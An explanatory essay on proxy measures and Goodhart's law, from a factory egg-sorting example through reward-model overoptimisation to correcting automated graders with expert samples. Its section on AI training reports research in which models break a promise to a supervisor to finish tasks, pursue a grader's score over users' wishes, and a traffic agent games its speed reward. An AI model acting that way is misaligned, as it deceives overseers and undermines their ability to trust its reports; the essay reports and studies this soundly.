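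Cronbach and Meehl could reply that chemists had good reasons for a claim that turned out to be false. Much of this dispute seems to be about the word "valid". Without that word, both sides can ask whether differences in anxiety cause differences in scores, and separately how good the evidence for this is. Borsboom's definition doesn't settle either question for a particular test, while Cronbach and Meehl mainly offer a way to answer the second.

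The causal definition also leaves out much that users of a test want to know. Temperature exists and causes mercury to expand in both kinds of glass, so both of Regnault's mercury thermometers count as valid, although they differed by 6.5° at the top of the range. Read literally, the definition would also make the mathematics test valid for measuring reading, because differences in reading ability cause some of the differences in scores. Someone choosing a test needs to know how much of the variation in scores comes from the attribute they care about, which Campbell and Fiske's method helps to estimate.

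The causal claim is also easy to over-interpret. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, limits it to differences between people. Differences in intelligence may explain why one person scores higher than another without describing any process inside either person's head. Finding such a process would require a model of how individuals answer the questions.

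Some disagreement remains even if we avoid the word "valid", because not every useful construct is a cause. *Deconstructing the construct*, by Schmittmann, Cramer, Borsboom and colleagues, describes three possibilities. An attribute may be the common cause of what we observe, as the temperature of a bath causes the readings on several thermometers in it. It may be the result of what we observe, as social status may result from income and education. Or it may be a network of things that affect one another. Depression could be like this if poor sleep causes tiredness and tiredness makes it hard to concentrate. A doctor might still find a total symptom score useful, but there would be no single underlying quantity for it to measure.

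Patients' symptoms would correlate whether they had a common cause or caused one another, so even well-confirmed correlations may not show which is true. Researchers could learn more by changing one symptom. If they helped patients sleep better and the patients' concentration improved, that would fit the view that symptoms cause one another. It wouldn't rule out a common cause, since better sleep might also relieve an underlying illness. But if the patients slept better and no other symptom changed, poor sleep would look more like a sign of the problem than a cause of the other symptoms.

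## What happens when a proxy becomes a goal

Regnault could trust his air thermometers partly because nobody gained anything from a high reading. Exam scores and sales figures are different, because people try to raise them.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on British monetary policy, that any pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote both in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's wording is more exact because it concerns a relationship between two quantities, which can collapse while the measurement stays accurate. If people paint objects blue to pass a colour test, the sensor still reads the colour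 correctly, but blue may no longer indicate the property the test was meant to detect.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of Goodhart effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Yudkowsky's factory can illustrate all four. Suppose the eggs contain different amounts of vanadium, and the manager, who can't afford to scan them, uses their blueness to estimate how much each contains.

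### Picking the bluest eggs

Measure vanadium in standard deviations above or below the average egg, and suppose that

blueness = vanadium + noise

The noise and the vanadium are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If an egg has a blueness of 4, how much vanadium should the manager expect?

The answer is 2. Vanadium and noise have the same distribution, so on average each supplies half of the total. When the variances differ, the split follows them, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show in a more general form:

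E(vanadium | blueness = b) = b × Var(vanadium) / (Var(vanadium) + Var(noise))

Here E is the expected value and Var is the variance. If the noise variance were a third as large, the same egg would have an expected vanadium content of 3.

Selecting for a high score also selects for noise that happened to raise the score, which is called the regressional effect. The table shows the average result when the manager takes the bluest egg from a batch.

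| Eggs in the batch | Blueness of the bluest egg | Its expected vanadium | Vanadium in the richest egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

A manager who picks the bluest egg and assumes it has as much vanadium as its color suggests will get less than expected every time, and will usually miss the egg with the most vanadium. But picking the bluest egg from a larger batch still yields more vanadium, so choosing a paler egg is never the better strategy.

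For this reason, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional effect isn't Goodhart's law. Its example is picking basketball players by height, which is an imperfect guide to ability among people of ordinary height and no worse a guide among the very tall. If the law covers every imperfect measure, it means only that people who can't measure something perfectly won't optimise it perfectly. The essay would reserve the name for failures beyond that unavoidable error.

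According to the essay, the correlation usually falls when we look only at high scorers. In the egg example, it is 0.71 for all eggs, 0.38 for the bluest tenth and 0.30 for the bluest hundredth. This happens because the bluest eggs vary less in blueness. Each extra unit of blueness still predicts half a unit of vanadium, however blue the egg.

Manheim replied that later work had either accepted or addressed many of these points. The remaining dispute seems to be about a word, and the factory manager can settle it by considering how the answer will be used. The manager can ignore the regressional effect when deciding which egg to pick, but has to halve the figure when promising a customer a certain amount of vanadium.

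### When the noise has heavier tails

That reassuring result depends on how the noise is distributed. The tail of a distribution is the part far from the average. In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare very quickly. In a heavy-tailed one, they remain fairly common, as they do in stock market returns.

Suppose the colour sensor is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. Its errors could have the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²), where x is the error. The errors still have mean zero and variance 1 and are still independent of the vanadium, so only the shape of their distribution has changed.

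| Blueness | Expected vanadium, normal noise | Expected vanadium, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Up to a blueness of 3, the heavy-tailed sensor is at least as good as the one with normal noise. Above 3, the eggs it scores as bluer contain less vanadium on average. An egg can score 10 because it contains a lot of vanadium or because the sensor makes a large error, and an error above 10 is roughly 700 times as common as an egg with more than 5 units of vanadium. Fewer than one egg in a trillion would score above 10 with normal noise. The heavy-tailed sensor gives about one egg in 4,500 a score above 10, and nearly all of these contain an ordinary amount of vanadium.

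In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of the target and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, the expected target falls back towards the overall average as the required score rises, so extreme selection is no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, the expected target instead grows without limit.

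Keeping only the highest scores can do harm even when the overall correlation between score and target is high. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be when errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern. At a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half can do harm. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

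Even when errors have light tails, heavy selection on a proxy can fail to raise the target if the size of the error depends on the target. An example from Kwa and colleagues can be applied to the factory. Suppose the sensor is exact for eggs with unusually high or low vanadium, but for eggs within one unit of the average it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The sensor is unbiased for every kind of egg, but a blueness of 10 almost certainly comes from an ordinary egg with a large error, because eggs whose vanadium is really 10 are much rarer. Under heavy selection for blueness, the expected vanadium again falls back to the average.

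### Eggs bluer than any seen before

In all these cases, the rule linking blueness to vanadium stays the same, and the manager only has to work out its consequences. In the extremal case, the manager applies a rule learned from ordinary eggs to eggs unlike them.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, the rule was too simple all along. Suppose that, leaving noise aside,

vanadium = b − 0.1b²

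where b is blueness. For eggs with a blueness between 0 and 1, this never differs from the straight line "vanadium = blueness" by more than 0.1, so a manager who has seen only such eggs has no reason to add the squared term. But vanadium peaks at 2.5 when blueness is 5, and an egg with a blueness of 10 has no more than the average egg.

In the second version, the rule was right for ordinary eggs, but a different process produces the extreme ones:

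vanadium = b + x if b ≤ a

vanadium = b + y if b > a

Perhaps vanadium can't colour an egg beyond a certain shade of blue, and anything bluer owes its colour to cobalt. A manager who accepts only eggs bluer than that shade would then get almost no vanadium. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Its readings would predict storm damage well except in the worst storms.

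More data on ordinary eggs would help little in either version. The manager needs to scan a few of the very blue ones.

### Painting cubes blue

So far the manager has only chosen among eggs. In the causal case, the manager does something to change their colour.

Take the earlier figures of 1,000 eggs, of which 980 contain vanadium, and 1,000 red cubes, of which 20 do. The manager notices that 98% of blue objects contain vanadium and has the cubes painted. For a cube,

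P(vanadium | painted blue) = P(vanadium) = 2%

The number of blue objects has doubled to 2,000, but the amount of vanadium hasn't changed. Only 1,000 of the blue objects contain vanadium, so someone who picks one at random has a 50% chance of finding any.

Nobody would make this mistake with paint, but it is easier to make when the causes are hidden. If the extra heartbeats in the CAST trial were only a sign of a damaged heart, then suppressing them was the same mistake.

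Some causal interventions improve the target and still ruin the proxy. Suppose that heat during an egg's formation raises both its blueness and its vanadium:

blueness = heat + noise₁

vanadium = heat + noise₂

If an egg's blueness and vanadium content are each the sum of the heat at which it formed and separate random noise, and heat and the two noises are independent with equal variances, then blueness and vanadium correlate at 0.5. If the factory then forms every egg at the highest temperature, the eggs contain more vanadium, but they no longer differ in heat, so the correlation drops to zero and colour can't show which eggs contain the most. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about students who sit two related tests. Teaching them general test-taking skills may raise their scores on both tests while making each score a poorer guide to the other.

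### Paying suppliers for blue eggs

In the adversarial case, someone else paints objects to pass the test. The factory pays $2 for every blue egg but counts them with a colour sensor, so a cube dyed blue also earns $2. Suppose a real egg costs a supplier $1.50, while a cube costs 50 cents and the dye 10 cents. The supplier earns 50 cents on an egg and $1.40 on a dyed cube. If the factory responds to the increase in blue objects by cutting its price to $1.40, suppliers of real eggs lose money and leave.

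Manheim and Garrabrant write the change in the supplier's aims as a sum:

supplier's new goal = supplier's old goal + factory's measure

When a proxy becomes a goal, the result is sometimes called a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

A supplier can also exploit the measure without changing a single egg or being paid for blueness. Suppose a supplier wants to get rid of old stock and knows that the factory accepts only the bluest eggs. In the factory's measure, blueness is vanadium plus noise. The supplier chooses what to send by a measure of its own:

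supplier's measure = age × noise

It sends old eggs that happen to look bluer than their vanadium content would suggest. Age and noise are unrelated among eggs in general, but they are correlated among the eggs the factory accepts. The factory thinks it is selecting for vanadium, but it is partly selecting for age. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this case to Campbell's law, which arguably predates Goodhart's and holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it.

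A cube dyed by a supplier is physically the same as one painted by the manager, but who coloured it matters for prevention. The manager can stop painting, whereas a supplier who learns that the factory now checks shape as well as colour can start moulding the cubes into eggs.

### Goodhart effects and disguised queries

A disguised query also substitutes a proxy for the target, but it can mislead even when nobody is optimising for the proxy. For example, a worker who wants to know whether the palladium egg will glow might ask a colleague whether it is a blegg. If the colleague is thinking about which bin it goes in and says no, the worker may wrongly conclude that it won't glow.

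The remedies differ too. The worker solves the problem by asking about glowing. The manager in the other examples already knew that the target was vanadium, and the problem could arise even if the manager never confused vanadium with blueness, as people do in surrogation. Stating the target more clearly would not have helped, because the dyed cubes would still not have been eggs.

Disguised queries and proxy measures can also cause problems together. A contract that pays "per blegg" leaves open which features matter, so suppliers will choose the cheapest reading. Rewriting the contract to pay for vanadium removes the ambiguity, but somebody still has to measure the vanadium. If they scan one egg from each crate, suppliers have a reason to put their best egg on top.

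### Training AI systems on a learned score

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every question, so chatbot developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a "reward model" to predict them. They then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly. This score is a proxy for what people want, and the training optimises it heavily.

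Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of the result in 2022, using models that are now old. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimised against the small models, by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

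The large model's score, which counted as the truth in this experiment, rose at first and then fell. For the best of n answers, it followed

true score = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The true score peaks when d is α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a logarithmic term. Larger reward models and more data both raised the true score that optimisation could reach.

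Gao and colleagues point out that the simple regressional effect can't explain the fall, because with normal noise a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Heavy tails could explain it. Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two public reward models and found that scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They suspect instead that the errors depend on the target, so that answers the reward model greatly overrates tend to be bad. They didn't search all possible answers, so they can't rule out heavy tails.

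The problem also occurs in some newer methods that train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, using the share of comparisons won, as judged by the language model GPT-4, in place of the true score.

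Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K the KL divergence allowed, then the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so moving further than about log M from the starting point gains nothing and risks a fall. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

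They tested the rule on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, treating a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth. For the smallest reward model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. They liken the task to picking the best of many normally distributed items from noisy comparisons, which is close to the manager's search for the richest egg. They haven't yet tested the rule with human judgements.

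These experiments treat the proxy as external to the system being trained. But a capable model can learn to predict how its trainers will score it, and may learn to pursue the score itself. This is hard to detect because a model that pursues a high score behaves identically to one that pursues good work whenever good work earns the high score.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it believes each prefers. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, describing an automated grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If both copies write code in whichever style they believe the grader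 rewards, the model is following the grader. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, between the grader and a fictional EU regulation, and among these other parties.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports results from applying the test to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The study used 36 retrained copies for each stage and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The models sided increasingly with the grader from the earliest stage to the latest, while their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

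A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model could finish only by using a tool it had explicitly promised a supervisor it would not use.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had improved the model.

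The researchers also tested models that others had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The method has weaknesses. When the researchers built a model to please users above all, the test did not show it preferring users to the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the model had not learned the preference well. The rise during o3's training was clear on only two of the four main sets and mixed on the others. The results concern coding tasks, so the same models may behave differently in ordinary conversation.

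### When a proxy survives

A proxy can remain useful even when people optimise for it. American states have strong reasons to raise their own test scores, yet trends in those scores still correlate strongly with trends on NAEP. Drugs prescribed to lower blood pressure do prevent strokes. Even in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score rose well above its starting point before it fell.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the possibilities by what happens as the required score rises towards its maximum.

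| Outcome | Correlation among the items that pass | Expected target |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some limit short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

The manager with normal noise is in the benign case. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the noise doesn't have to be independent of the target. Let a be the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. If target and error are jointly normal and a is larger than b, then for a high threshold m

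E(target | score > m) ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With equal variances and no covariance, the result would be m/2, as with the eggs. The covariance between score and target is a + c, so in the normal case, if a proxy starts out positively correlated with its target, selecting on it keeps raising the target, however strong the selection.

In their strong case, where the distributions are not normal, the target is never negative and large errors occur mostly when it is small, as if the eggs poorest in vanadium had the most erratic colours. Selecting for the score then drives the target towards zero. The target falls faster when the error's tail is *lighter*, the reverse of what happens with independent errors. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing how the error depends on the target, as well as the shape of the error's distribution.

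Someone optimising a proxy can limit the damage by staying close to the conditions in which the proxy worked. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines both proxies and reward hacking relative to those conditions. A proxy is a score that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a worse result on the true goal than the base policy did.

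In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. A system trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while the cars on the ramps stayed stuck.

Laidlaw and colleagues then added a penalty for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. The table gives the true reward in four of their tests; higher is better. In the pandemic test, the proxy left out the political damage some decisions would cause, and in the glucose test it put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.

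| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tried |

With the penalty, optimizing the same proxies that had led to disaster gave better results than the base policy in every test, though only slightly better for the pandemic. In the insulin test, a penalty on unusual doses did not improve on the base policy, but a penalty on unusual situations did. A system that gives slightly less insulin each time differs little from the base policy dose by dose, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because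 they could see the true reward, whereas a developer who can't see it would have to guess.

They also prove a lower limit on the true gain. Measure gains in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be the correlation between proxy and goal there. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The quantity χ² measures how far behaviour has moved. It is the ratio of each situation's new frequency to its old frequency, averaged over the new behaviour, minus 1.

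The manager moves away from the base policy by being more selective. Keeping only the bluest fifth of the eggs makes each of those eggs five times as common as before, so χ² is 4. If blueness is normally distributed, the proxy gain is 1.40. With a correlation of 0.8, the true gain must be at least (1.40 − 1.20)/0.8, or 0.25. If the manager keeps only the bluest hundredth, the proxy gain rises to 2.67, but the term subtracted from it rises to 5.97, so the bound no longer guarantees any true gain. If vanadium and noise were jointly normal, the true gains would be 1.12 and 2.13, far above the bound. The bound is so low because it must also cover heavy-tailed sensors and errors that depend on the target.

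The guarantee covers only situations that sometimes occur under the base policy. A manager who has never bought a dyed cube can't tell from past deliveries how useful blueness will be once suppliers start dyeing cubes.

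## How to evaluate a property that is hard to measure

To find out how useful blueness still is, the factory manager would have to scan some of the new deliveries. Checking a few cases with a reference measure is the central step in a procedure that suits most proxies:

1. Name the decision, and the result that would change it.
2. List what else could produce the same score.
3. Try the proxy on cases with known answers.
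4. Check a random sample with a reference measure.
5. Use several measures with different weaknesses, and keep some out of sight of the people being measured.
6. Compare the scores with later outcomes.

Suppose a school district tries out a new science course and then asks 10,000 pupils to explain in writing why the seasons change. The district will keep the course if at least 60% of them understand the answer. Experts can't read that many explanations, so an automatic grader marks them and passes 70%.

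Setting the 60% cut-off in advance stops people from choosing one that suits the result. It also shows how accurate the measure has to be. If the true figure is 40%, a rough estimate is enough, but if it is 59%, hardly any practical measure could distinguish it from 60%.

The district should then ask what else could explain the 70% pass rate. Perhaps the grader passes any long answer, or any answer containing "tilt" and "axis", and teachers have drilled those words. Suppose a pass rate this high has a 60% chance of occurring if most pupils understand and a 50% chance if they have only learned the words. By Bayes' rule, the result multiplies the odds that most pupils understand by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, which is hardly any evidence. The district can also use each rival explanation to design a test.

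### Cases with known answers

The district can write some explanations itself, including correct ones that are short and plain and wrong ones that are long and full of the right words. It needs both kinds, because a grader that passes everything will make no mistakes on the correct ones.

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested language models as graders on answers of known quality, which they built from a bank of true and false statements. They added empty but authoritative-sounding phrases to some of the answers. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, always chose the more elaborate one. But it penalised answers padded with obvious filler, so a test that only added filler would not have revealed this bias. Among the fifteen models tested, the bias was strong in several cheap ones and absent in the most capable ones,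 so a result for one grader may not hold for another.

Researchers who deliberately train a flaw into an AI model to see whether a test detects it are using the same method.

Finding no errors in a few cases is weak evidence that a grader is accurate. If the grader handles 30 wordy but wrong answers correctly, its error rate on such answers could still be almost 10%, because a grader with that error rate has about a 5% chance of getting all 30 right. Invented cases may also be easier than real ones. The correct answers also have to be known. De Luc tested thermometers in mixtures of hot and cold water, but his calculation of the mixtures' true temperature relied on a disputed theory of heat.

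### Checking a random sample

Experts now read 200 of the 10,000 explanations, chosen at random.

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 96 | 44 | 140 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The grader wrongly passes 44 answers and wrongly fails 4, so it overstates the pass rate by 40 in 200, or 20 points. Subtracting this from its score on the whole pile gives

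0.70 − (44 − 4)/200 = 0.50

The district would have kept the course on the grader's figure and should drop it on the corrected one.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method of this kind, which also works for medians and for relationships between variables. For a simple average, they note, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. The estimate is uncertain because the 200 answers may be unrepresentative, and to a much smaller extent because the 10,000 may be. Its 95% confidence interval extends on either side by

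1.96 × √(variance of the grader's errors / 200 + variance of the grader's marks / 10,000)

Count a wrong pass as an error of 1, a wrong fail as −1 and a correct mark as 0. The variance of the errors is then 48/200 − 0.2² = 0.20, and the variance of the marks is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This gives

1.96 × √(0.20/200 + 0.21/10,000) ≈ 0.063

The corrected pass rate is 50%, give or take about 6 points. The experts' 200 judgements alone also give 50%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25/200), or about 7 points. Adding 10,000 automatic marks narrows the margin by less than one point.

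The two methods give the same 50% only because the grader happened to pass 70% of the sample too. Suppose the sample had instead contained 150 answers that the grader passed and 50 that it failed, and experts had accepted 103 of the first group and 3 of the second. The experts' verdicts alone would then give 53%, and the corrected figure would be 48%, because the method subtracts the whole 5-point excess of passes. This subtracts too much, because in the original table experts accept 69% of the answers that the grader passes and 7% of those it fails. With that gap of 62 points, 5 points too many passes should raise the experts' figure by only about 3 points. Subtracting 3 points gives 50%.

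*PPI++* (2023) makes this adjustment by setting the grader's weight. The table shows how different graders would affect the margin of error, in points on either side of the estimate.

| Evidence | Full weight on the grader | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' 200 judgements alone | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| With the district's grader | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| With a grader that passes 70% at random | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| With a grader that always agrees with the experts | 1.0 | 1.0 |

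A useless grader given full weight makes the estimate worse than having no grader, but with the best weight it does no harm, at least in large samples. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the weighted method beats experts alone only if the correlation between grader and experts exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checks. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 checks and 0.35 for 10.

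### Why the grader helps so little

With the best weight and an unlimited pile of automatic marks, the grader has the same effect as multiplying the number of expert checks by

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the experts'. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better if it uses only the two sets of yes-or-no marks. In the district's case ρ is 0.57, so the grader turns 200 checks into the equivalent of at most 295. Marking a million more explanations automatically wouldn't raise that limit.

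A grader can have a high agreement rate with experts, the figure people often report, even if its marks don't correlate with theirs. If 90% of answers are good, a grader that passes every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time. But its marks never vary, so they can't be used to tell good answers from bad ones, and the corrected estimate is as uncertain as one based on the experts' sample alone.

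Dorner and colleagues also consider a grader whose agreement rate is no higher than the score of the system it is grading, as can happen when an older AI model grades a newer one. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the grader can at best double the value of the expert checks. In their experiments, larger gains appeared only when strong models judged much weaker ones.

### What the correction assumes

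Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how good the grader is. But, as Song and colleagues explain, the basic method makes three other assumptions:

- The checked answers are a random sample of the pile. If experts choose which to read, they may pick the ones that look doubtful, and the grader's errors on those won't match its errors elsewhere.
- The grader wasn't trained on the checked answers. Otherwise it will make unusually few errors on them, and the correction will be too small.
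- The information the grader needs is available for every answer.

Data alone can rarely confirm the first two conditions, so people have to design the check to meet them. Some departures from these conditions are manageable. Experts can check more of the failed answers than the passed ones, as long as every answer has a known chance of selection and they weight the results accordingly. A district with no separate training data can split its checked answers into groups and mark each group with a grader trained on the others.

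A correction that is right for one pile may be wrong for the next. Suppose the grader passes 60% of a second year's explanations. Subtracting 20 points again would give 40%. But in the first year the grader passed 96% of the good answers and 44% of the bad ones. If those rates still hold and g is the share of good answers, then

0.60 = 0.96g + 0.44(1 − g)

so g is about 0.31. The second pile has more bad answers for the grader to pass by mistake, and the right correction is 29 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, because it still works when the share of good answers changes. It is less precise. By their formula for its variance, the range would be about 10 points either side in the first year and 13 in the second. And if teachers have started drilling the key words,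 the 44% will itself have risen, and experts will have to check a new sample.

The same error rates also make courses look more alike in raw scores than they are. If one pile's share of good answers is 10 percentage points higher than another's, this grader scores it only 5.2 points higher (10 × (0.96 − 0.44) = 5.2).

An average correction can also hide errors that differ between groups. If a grader overrates long answers by 35 points and short ones by 5, and there are equal numbers of each, subtracting 20 points from every answer gives the right total but unfairly leaves each short answer 15 points too low. For AI graders that report their confidence, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts that confidence to match how often the grader is right within each identifiable group, such as answers written by a model from the grader's own family. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad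 Judges* (2026) instead builds the grader's two error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of item.

### Measures with different weaknesses

The district could add a second test, such as asking pupils to predict the seasons on a planet with no tilt. Suppose 20% of pupils who don't understand would pass it anyway. If its errors are unrelated to the grader's, only about 9% of those pupils (0.44 × 0.20) would pass both. If both tests reward the same memorised phrases, up to 20% would. Two measures are much more useful when they fail for different reasons. Campbell and Fiske's comparison of traits and methods can help to check whether they do.

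Combining different measures also makes it harder to raise a score without improving the target. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict sales. A misleading advertisement can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Those people probably won't stay long on the website, so also measuring the time they spend there reduces the error.

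Keeping a measure secret helps for the same reason that NAEP is useful alongside state tests. If teachers don't know about the planet question, they can't drill pupils on it. If the visible score rises by ten points and the hidden one by two, most of the gain may be specific to the visible test. The hidden measure has to be replaced once its content leaks.

People want to know why a score changed, and secrecy and complexity make that harder to explain. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants were generally sceptical of elaborate indices that nobody could explain and preferred simple ones. A district could publish the kinds of question it will ask but keep the questions themselves secret.

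### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

The last step is to check whether high scores lead to the results people wanted. That can take years, so Athey and colleagues propose combining several early outcomes into a "surrogate index", a prediction of the long-term outcome.

The method uses two sets of data. An older set, in which researchers can see both early and late outcomes, shows how the first predict the second. An experiment then shows how a new programme changes the early outcomes. Suppose, with invented figures, that in the older data each extra point in mathematics goes with $200 a year in adult earnings and each extra point in reading with $100. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 3 points and reading scores by 4, the predicted effect on earnings is

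3 × $200 + 4 × $100 = $1,000 a year

This is right if three assumptions hold:

- Nothing else distinguishes the treated people from the untreated, after allowing for their known characteristics. Randomisation ensures this.
- The early outcomes screen off the treatment from the late outcome, which is Prentice's main condition. If smaller classes also improve social skills that raise earnings without affecting test scores, the index will miss that benefit.
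- People with the same early outcomes and background have the same average late outcome in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme for people on welfare. In Riverside, a randomised trial in the late 1980s compared 4,405 people offered the programme with 1,040 who weren't. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict the nine-year effect from the early ones, using 13,725 people at three other sites as the older data. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

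| Quarters of early results | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was almost exactly right and the naive estimate was nearly twice the true figure. The programme's effect was large at first and then shrank. The index accounted for this because it used data from the other sites on how strongly early employment usually predicts later outcomes.

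With only one quarter of data, though, the index was much further off than the naive estimate, and someone using it at the time wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough. The researchers could check because they had the later results. Once they knew a person's first six quarters, being in the programme made a difference of only 0.4 points to later employment, which is consistent with screening off. The difference was 5.2 points when they knew only the first quarter.

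The third assumption failed its test. People in Riverside did about 1.1 points worse than people elsewhere with the same background and the same results in the first six quarters, a difference too large to put down to chance. The estimate may still have been accurate because, if the gap is the same for everyone, the index overpredicts employment equally for the treated and untreated groups, and the difference between them doesn't change. The gap would distort the estimate if it were larger for people with good early results.

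The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the screening-off assumption, the six-quarter data would be consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points. Without the assumption that the sites are comparable, the range would be −7.6 to 19.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have already predicted late outcomes correctly in several studies.

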